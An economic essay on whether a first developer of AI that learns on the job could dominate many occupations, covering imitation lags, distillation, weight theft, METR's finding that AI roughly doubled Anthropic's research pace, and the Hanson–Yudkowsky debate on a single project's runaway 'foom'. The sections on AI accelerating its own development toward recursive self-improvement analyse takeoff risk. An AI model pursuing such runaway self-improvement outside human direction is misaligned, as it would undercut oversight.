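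These reasons mostly explain why a firm's second AI accountant would settle in quickly. The lead-time condition is about the first AI to enter a field, which has no AI colleagues to learn from. The developer would also need enough chips, licences in regulated professions, and customers willing to put up with a beginner. Slow feedback in fields such as litigation would also delay the developer.

Secrecy could lengthen the lead, because rivals would have no reason to change direction if a developer used its learner only internally. But a developer can't put AI workers into hundreds of occupations without anyone noticing. It would have to enter most of those occupations after its rivals knew that such a learner was possible, so the useful part of the lead is roughly the time they would need to reproduce it.

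In December 2025, Patel doubted that any developer would have a clear lead. He compared continual learning with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but developers have been improving it ever since. Patel expected some developer to release a partial form of continual learning in 2026, with the human-level form perhaps another 5 to 10 years away. He agreed that a sudden, complete solution would decide the competition.

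If continual learning arrives gradually, the lead, L, has to be measured separately for each improvement. The first partial learner might have a six-month lead but learn too slowly to master many fields. By the time someone built a learner that could master 200 fields a month, several companies might be only one small improvement behind.

### Copying the method and copying the experience

To match the leader, a rival needs a learning method that works and an AI that has practised with it. The method may be a few ideas that fit in a research paper or an engineer's head, while the experience is spread across billions of weights and in notes and case records. The lead time L ends when a rival has the method, even though its AI lawyer has not yet handled any cases.

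Sutskever and Patel disagree about how much a rival can learn from the product. Patel thought that trying out a continual learning feature would make it clear how the developer had built it. Sutskever had told him, in the interview published a week earlier, that a release would show people "that something different is possible, and that is information," but not how to do it.

A competitor's release of a human-like learner can give a company valuable information about its own chance of finding one. Suppose the search would cost $1 billion and success would be worth $5 billion. If the company thinks it has a 10 percent chance, the expected return is $500 million, and it will spend the money on something else. If the release raises its estimate to 60 percent, the expected return is $3 billion, and it will start looking.

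The arrival of reasoning models is probably the closest precedent. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published neither the training method nor the model's full reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works in much the same way, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind o1-preview. This case fits Sutskever's description well, since OpenAI had shown that something was possible and another company then found a way to do it.

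Staff who change companies can pass on a method much faster and can say which approaches failed. Patel says top AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who has hired them from competitors. But a departing engineer can't memorize a model's billions of weights. She might know how the company chose its training cases and which mistakes its AI lawyer used to make. That would save a rival some time, but the rival's AI would still have to do most of the practice.

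A published paper can likewise explain a learning algorithm completely without containing anything that an AI learned at a law firm. Publishing the model's weights would release what it had learned, but a developer with a big lead in experience would be unlikely to do that.

Developers already guard their methods closely. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, on the condition that Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

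Distillation is different because it can transfer experience. A rival could rent the leader's AI lawyer, ask it many questions and train its own model on the answers, without knowing how the AI lawyer had learned. Suppose the leader spent $1 billion on mastering litigation, and the rival buys a million answers at $10 each. If those answers transfer half of the leader's experience, the rival has spent $10 million to get within 25 percent of the leader's error rate.

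Nobody knows whether half is realistic. A developer that distils its own specialists can train the student on the probability of every possible next word, but an outsider usually has only the finished answer. The model that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on their specialists' recorded work is a rough guide to how well an outsider could do. It came close to the specialists in two subjects but fell well behind in the other two. Some of that loss probably came from training one model on four subjects, which a rival copying only an AI lawyer wouldn't need to do.

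Distillation also copies the leader's model only as it was when it answered the rival's questions. A rival that distilled it again every month would always be at least a month behind, and would learn only what the answers revealed. It could not question a version that a bank kept for its own use. The leader might also notice an account asking a million legal questions and close it.

Theft could transfer the first developer's whole advantage at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if American companies soon train an AI researcher better than any human one, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Stolen weights would contain the results of the training method and all the experience the model had stored. They would go out of date as the original model kept learning, but the thief could keep training its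 copy with its own customers.

### Why no lead has run away so far

Patel wrote in December 2025 that the three leading developers swapped places at least once a month, with others not far behind. People had expected earlier feedback loops, such as those based on chatbot use and on model-generated training data, to entrench a leader, but he thought these had done very little to reduce competition. He wrote that something had cancelled out every runaway advantage, possibly poaching, rumours or reverse engineering.

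This is good evidence that methods leak. It is weaker evidence that experience would leak too, because the models of 2025 learned so little from being used. Sutskever told Patel that rivals also stay close because they pre-train on the same data, which makes their models similar. He said differences start to appear only in reinforcement learning, where each company trains in its own way. But an AI that had worked for two years at one developer's clients would have data that no rival shared.

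A small example of this may already exist. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a technical area where closed developers, which keep their weights private, could dominate open-weight ones, possibly by training directly on user feedback. A company that publishes its weights for others to run sees much less of that feedback.

### Current gaps between developers

Open-weight models give some idea of how long imitation takes. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on an index designed for comparisons over time. The lag is the number of days between the two. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 800 fields a developer could master in that time.

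| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | Fields at 20 a month | Fields at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | 47 | 466 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 85 | 800 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 62 | 624 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 42 | 420 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 115 | 800 |

Lags of this length would not let a slow developer get far, but a fast one could occupy at least half the economy.

The lag also grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323, while the current leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Those lags measure how long ago closed models reached Kimi's and Ergo's scores, and open models could take more or less time than that to reach Fable 5.2's.

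Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword had measured the same kind of gap and forecast when it would close in a post titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that day, Raschka's figure was still three months.

Other measurements vary. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capabilities. The lag is longer in hacking and computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) places the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

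Public tests may make imitators look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but that preparation doesn't help the model much with an unfamiliar job.

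The choice of test can change when a rival seems to have caught up. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B are counted from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. But SemiAnalysis, using a composite of four benchmarks, found that open models matched GPT-4o only in December of that year, with DeepSeek V3, which makes the lag about seven months. In the six-month example, an error of about five months could decide whether the developer fills every field.

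The leading closed developers are much closer together. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Anthropic's second-best model and closer to the top than any Gemini model since February. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were at the top together in November. Hong tested both on tasks from Epoch's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees.

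One model can lead another in a particular field even when the two tie on a general index. Kan and colleagues tested models in eleven domains and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but called it bad at software engineering.

All of these gaps are between models that don't learn on the job, and developers built most of these models with methods their rivals already understood. The first developer of a human-like learner could keep its lead longer, because rivals might have to find a missing idea as well as carry out a known plan. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

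### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead could grow if the leader's AI helped build its successor. The leader would then improve its AI faster than its rivals, and each new version would be better at AI research.

The best measurement of this effect comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

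METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because Anthropic tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies did.

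METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4 percent.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold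 by mid-July.

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build a human-like learner. METR's results show that AI can greatly speed up AI research without learning as people do, but the faster research may still not produce a human-like learner, since improving scores on well-specified tasks may be easier than building one.

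The speed-up lengthens the leader's lead only if rivals don't speed up too. If a rival had been level with Anthropic in October 2025 and had kept to the old pace while Anthropic doubled it, the rival would now be behind by about as much progress as the old pace produced in a year. But OpenAI is level with Anthropic on Epoch's index. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount, although OpenAI's private models may have been further ahead at the start, and Anthropic's may be further ahead now.

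If every developer speeds up equally, leads get shorter. A rival three months behind at the old pace would be only six weeks behind if everyone moved twice as fast. Court cases and clinical trials would still take as long as before, so the leader would have less time to master fields that depend on them before rivals caught up, which would support Sutskever's case.

The result may be different if the acceleration keeps compounding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If progress reaches eight times the old pace and a rival follows the same path three months later, the leader is ahead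 by two years of progress at the old pace. The leader might use that advantage to build a learner that masters 400 fields a month instead of 20, and three months would then be enough to secure all 800.

Automated research could also make imitation harder. Lifland and colleagues define their milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Such a company would have few people whom a rival could usefully hire, and perhaps few who understood how its newest model worked. But rivals' AI researchers would be better at reconstructing a method from a finished product. Rivals can also get part of the speed-up by renting the leader's released models for their own research.

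### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They debated it again in person in 2011. Much of their disagreement was about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this view with mechanical gears leading to the steam engine and then the railway. Many people contribute, and each invention gives others something to build on. Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of content, meaning a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He thought no single team could produce it all, so teams would have to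 trade with each other.

He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool whose tools were so good at improving its tools that it outgrew the whole economy. He then compared it with Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart had hoped that better tools for thinking would help people make still better tools. His ideas spread through the computer industry, but his team never came close to dominating it.

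Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than a large amount of knowledge. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, and a fairly small number of changes gave humans control of the planet. If the same was true of AI, a project with the right design could gather the knowledge itself.

Yudkowsky also had an answer to Hanson's economic comparisons. Even if knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because its discoveries soon reach other countries. But an AI that improved its own design might keep the gains to itself. Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) returns to the problem in a section on local and distributed intelligence explosions.

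Patel's single-winner scenario combines the two positions. He agrees with Hanson that capability comes mainly from a mass of practical experience gathered across the economy. But in his scenario one company collects and keeps all of that experience, which makes it a local explosion in Yudkowsky's sense. Sutskever is closer to Yudkowsky on the importance of insight, since his company is looking for a missing idea about how to generalize, but he expects other companies to catch up, which is closer to Hanson's view.

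Later events support Hanson on how quickly advances spread. The lags in Raschka's table are between two and six months, and no developer has moved far ahead of the rest. Hanson was also right that AI would need enormous amounts of content. Patel quotes Beren Millidge as saying that developers spend "billions of dollars" on experts, including doctors and people with PhDs, to write questions and example answers for AI to learn from. Millidge compares this with the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders tried to program in specialists' knowledge by hand.

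Hanson was less accurate about the form AI would take. According to Häggström's *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he expected computer emulations of human brains, which people would copy cheaply and put to work. The AI that arrived is a network trained on text. One such network can do a wide range of jobs, so a single company can own content that Hanson expected to be spread across many companies.

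Yudkowsky can cite that generality and METR's evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the acceleration he predicted may be starting. But any such acceleration follows years of spending on data and computing power by several large companies that are nearly level with each other, and no single insight has yet put one project far ahead of the others.

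Neither man has seen a clear test of whether on-the-job experience would spread between developers as easily as training data has so far. Developers have copied text from the same internet and hired experts from the same professions. If the next data comes from inside a hospital where one developer's AI has already worked for two years, a rival may have no public copy to train on and no expert to hire who has seen all the cases.

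## What the present AI market shows

No company yet sells an AI that learns a job the way a person does, so today's market can't show which companies would win if such AI existed. It does show how developers behave when entering each field takes money and specialist data. In late 2026, a few developers, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell general models for nearly every kind of office work. Different developers mostly don't lead in different fields, as they would if these requirements alone kept companies apart. Of the four outcomes, today's market is closest to a generalist oligopoly.

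### Whether leaders in one field lead in others

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

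Epoch AI acknowledges that much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose three companies have each released four generations of models, and every model beats all models from earlier generations at both law and medicine. Within each generation, the best model at law is the worst at medicine, and vice versa. The rank correlation between law and medicine across all twelve models would still be 0.89, even though a law firm and a hospital would rank the newest three in opposite orders.

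Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for differences of this kind by splitting the scores into components. Each component is a weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models left over from earlier components. The first gives every test a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variation. The second accounts for much less. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. That fits Anthropic's emphasis on AI agents that write code, although the second component is barely distinguishable from noise.

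Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it gets better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on training data for particular industries as somewhat stronger evidence.

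The contingent world is the harder case for Sutskever, because in it every field is expensive, as he assumes, yet the developers have entered them all. His argument could still hold if entering a field today costs much less than mastering it. A developer can now improve its model's legal work by hiring lawyers to write practice problems, but giving the model years of litigation experience might cost far more.

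Kan and colleagues tested the newest models and found that the leaders perform almost equally well overall but differ in particular fields. Epoch AI warns that its general index may give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its own field.

### Who sells the most

Companies buy much of their AI through APIs, which let their own software send requests to a model. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, estimates that Anthropic now receives more than half of API spending. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and other measures give different results.

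| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending through APIs, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Business spending through APIs, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share among American companies that pay through Ramp, May 2026 | 41% | 39% | not reported |
| Main platform for building AI agents, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The Ramp figures come from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in Ramp's data, which covers more than 70,000 American companies. The last row comes from *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), a survey in which 162 companies named the main platform they build agents on. The survey counts each company once, whereas the spending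 figures give most weight to the heaviest users. Anthropic seems to have fewer customers that rely mainly on its platform, but some that spend a great deal.

On Menlo Ventures' figures, the Herfindahl–Hirschman score for concentration in API spending rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in a year. Three equal suppliers would score 3,333 and two would score 5,000. OpenAI and the other leading supplier both gained share, mostly from Google, so the rise is weaker evidence of a move toward a single winner than the score alone would suggest.

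Total revenue is also split between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Both companies lost money, so neither yet has the profits of a market winner.

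### Different leaders for different uses

The best evidence of specialization comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software makers can use hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines which models OpenRouter's customers chose during 2025 for twelve categories of use, including programming, law, health and translation. No model led in all twelve. Concentration was higher within most categories than across the whole marketplace. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration, and translation scored nearly 8,000.

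Specialized competitors would produce this gap between the two kinds of score. In the earlier example, where ten specialists each held 55 percent of their own field, the score was 3,250 inside each field and only 1,000 across the economy. But on OpenRouter, the same few companies led in most categories, and Google led in just over half. Their leads were also short. Programmers favoured Anthropic's models until xAI released a cheap, fast coding model in August 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest overall share at some point in the year. A company that had mastered programming through long experience should not have lost first place so easily.

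Some of the differences between uses reflect price rather than skill. Programmers chose models with high benchmark scores, while translators used much weaker ones. Legal users paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for people trying to raise a website's position in search results. This may not contradict the argument that a litigant would pay a lot for a slightly better lawyer, because most of these legal users were probably sorting or summarizing documents, where an error matters less than it would in court.

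Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of all paid use of language models, and according to Demirer and colleagues, its customers are disproportionately technology start-ups. Market shares on OpenRouter in 2025 also differ sharply from the shares of business spending that Menlo Ventures reports. The pattern of changing leaders is therefore more informative than any particular percentage.

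### How customers choose and switch

When customers use several suppliers, it is harder for one company to dominate the market. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Demirer and colleagues later found that, among companies renting models from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. However, most of those companies still used one model for over 90 percent of their work, and seemed to be trying out the others rather than matching models to tasks.

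The Azure figures count models, not suppliers, and nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A company that used two versions of OpenAI's models counts as using several, while one that used OpenAI through Azure and Anthropic elsewhere may count as using only one. Marshall's survey captures more of this use of multiple suppliers. Of 75 companies with OpenAI's agent platform, 69 percent made it their main one, but only 38 percent of the 45 companies with Anthropic's platform made Anthropic's their main one. At least on this measure, Anthropic is often the additional supplier.

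A company can give 95 percent of its work to one AI model and still switch to another a few months later. Begeek reports that companies in Ramp's data switch readily in response to performance, prices and restrictions on data. On OpenRouter, none of the ten leading models in December 2025 had existed in February of that year.

Customers don't all switch to the best or cheapest product. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. They estimated that a host that raises its price by 10 percent loses about 10 percent of its business, so its revenue stays almost unchanged. Hosts of the same model should be the most interchangeable suppliers in AI, and if customers treated them as interchangeable, almost all would leave the more expensive host. However, hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate is based on daily price changes,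 so it misses customers who take months to switch.

New models also took less business from rivals than one might expect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's main models hardly changed. Either Anthropic's customers wanted something that other developers didn't offer, or they found it easier to upgrade than to switch companies. The second explanation would mean that customers were somewhat attached to their supplier even before the AI could learn anything about them.

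### A coding specialist and its purchase

Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a good test of whether a specialized model can compete with general ones. Like its predecessor, it is a version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with further training for programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares it with two leading general models.

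| | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent index of coding tests | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| Cursor's own test, general models at highest settings | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Cursor's own test, general models at default settings | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

Composer came third on the independent index, but its fast version cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus at its highest setting. If the index is roughly the percentage of tasks a model completes, Opus completes four more tasks per 100 than Composer and costs $370 more, or about $92 for each additional task completed. A company would pay that to save an hour of an engineer's time, but not to save five minutes.

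Composer is therefore a specialist in its training but not in Sutskever's sense. Cursor entered programming, the most crowded field, despite Anthropic's position there, instead of picking another field. It offered slightly lower quality at a much lower price, as the weaker firm does in Shaked and Sutton's model.

General developers have meanwhile taken over most of the coding market, although independent companies also grew. Menlo Ventures estimates that revenue from general developers' coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. General developers' share rose from less than a quarter to about 70 percent.

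SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has bought Cursor and by early December had renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's "SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build..." (December 2026). In April 2026 SpaceX had obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for their joint work instead. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes plans to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computing power.

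This resembles what happened in the seed industry, where large companies bought the biotechnology start-ups once they needed to combine several kinds of research. Such a purchase combines a specialist's customers and records of their work with a general developer's computing power and a shared model that can serve other fields. If these purchases became common, the economy would end up with a few generalists even if specialists mastered their fields first. However, this purchase strengthened a developer that sells much less to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it may have made the oligopoly more competitive.

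### The record of other specialists

General models have overtaken specialists before. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights whose training text was about half financial. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, soon beat it on several standard tests of financial language. Epoch AI describes a similar shift in language research, where models trained simply to predict web text beat systems built for particular tasks. The Batch notes that new models made only for software engineering have become rarer as general models from Anthropic and OpenAI have captured the market.

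These cases show that extra training data in one field can help less than a better general model. They are weaker evidence about on-the-job learning, because most of the financial news and filings Bloomberg collected described the work of traders and analysts without recording how they did it. A general developer could get plenty of similar text, but couldn't easily get two years of an AI's own trades and the reasons behind them.

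Specialization is much more visible among companies that sell applications. Menlo Ventures reports that established software companies have 91 percent of the market for AI applications in IT departments and 68 percent in human resources, while newer AI companies have 96 percent in coding. Many of these companies pay to use other companies' models, so they don't count as developers. Their customers and records could become more valuable if models began to learn from use. An application company can also become a developer, as Cursor did.

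Quirke and colleagues, who want many specialist models instead of a few general ones, also appeal to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which says that output is highest when all producers concentrate on what they do relatively well, even if one is better at everything. Suppose a leading developer earns $10 for each hour a chip spends on programming and $4 for each hour on law, while a weaker rival earns $3 from either. If the leader has too few chips to meet demand in both fields, it should use them all for programming and leave law to the rival.

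Ricardo was explaining trade between countries, whose workers mostly stay where they are, but AI companies can sell or rent chips to each other. The leader earns $4 an hour from legal work and the rival only $3, so both would be better off if the leader rented the rival's chips for $3.50 an hour. Comparative advantage would protect the rival only while something, such as a long supply contract or a regulator, kept the leader from getting more chips.

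### Oligopoly or commodity

Economists disagree about whether to worry more about a few powerful companies or about an industry in which nobody can make a profit. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic" but also highly contested. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight. A model typically remained the best at its price for only a few months.

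The OECD nevertheless expects the pressures towards concentration to intensify. It cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, among others, on the advantages a first mover could gain from user data, customer lock-in, AI that improves itself and privileged access to the best models. It also lists "durable leadership through cumulative learning" as a risk. Leadership in models has not been durable so far, but this is only weak evidence against that risk, because today's models do very little cumulative learning.

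Grogan, who takes the commodity view, says the cost of training OpenAI's models rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5, while each generation improved less than the one before. DeepSeek reported training R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, for under $6 million. Grogan concludes that expensive training gives no lasting protection from competitors.

That conclusion has held up well. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, and that open-weight models cost almost 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Grogan's prediction that application companies would displace the AI developers has not come true so far. Menlo Ventures puts the leading developers' share of business spending on AI at 69 percent, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Open models account for 19 percent of usage but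 only 4 percent of spending, which implies that customers pay five to six times as much per unit of use for closed models.

Both findings make sense if old capabilities become cheap while customers keep buying new ones. Any given level of performance got cheaper during 2025, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. A leading developer can therefore charge a high price as long as it keeps producing something rivals can't yet match. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has been strict about discounts for customers that use up the tokens they bought, which would be hard for a seller of a commodity. It also reports that this gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

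Slower growth could make that flexibility more important. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on using AI grew more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, so both leaders could expand without taking customers from each other. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports Ramp figures showing that AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October, equivalent to only about 22 percent over a full year. If that pace lasted, the leaders would have to get more of their growth by taking business from rivals, and would probably cut prices to do it.

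### What would look different with AI that learns on the job

If experience gained on the job came to matter, several of the measurements above would change, and how they changed would depend on whether continual learning was producing specialized competitors or a winner-take-all market.

| Measurement | Today | If specialists were emerging | If one winner were emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a lead in one field lasts | Usually months | Years, with different leaders in different fields | Years, with the same leader in most fields |
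| Rankings of systems available at the same time | Somewhat different by field | Increasingly different as the systems work | The same system first nearly everywhere |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman scores | Higher inside most fields than overall | A wide and lasting gap between the two | Both high and close together |
| Effect of a rival's better new model | Customers may move within weeks | Little, in fields with an experienced leader | Little, in any field |

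Measuring the second row would require a new kind of test. Benchmarks usually compare models as their developers release them. Two continual learners could tie at release and be far apart a year later because one had spent the year working in hospitals and the other in law firms. Researchers would have to test the same systems repeatedly and record how much work each had done. They would also need tests that the organizations using the systems hadn't already used to train them.

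Customers' behaviour would be another clue. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers could drop the previous version within days because it had learned nothing from working for them. If they began to keep an older AI after a better one came out, and to insist that its replacement start with what the older one had learned, they would be paying partly for its experience.
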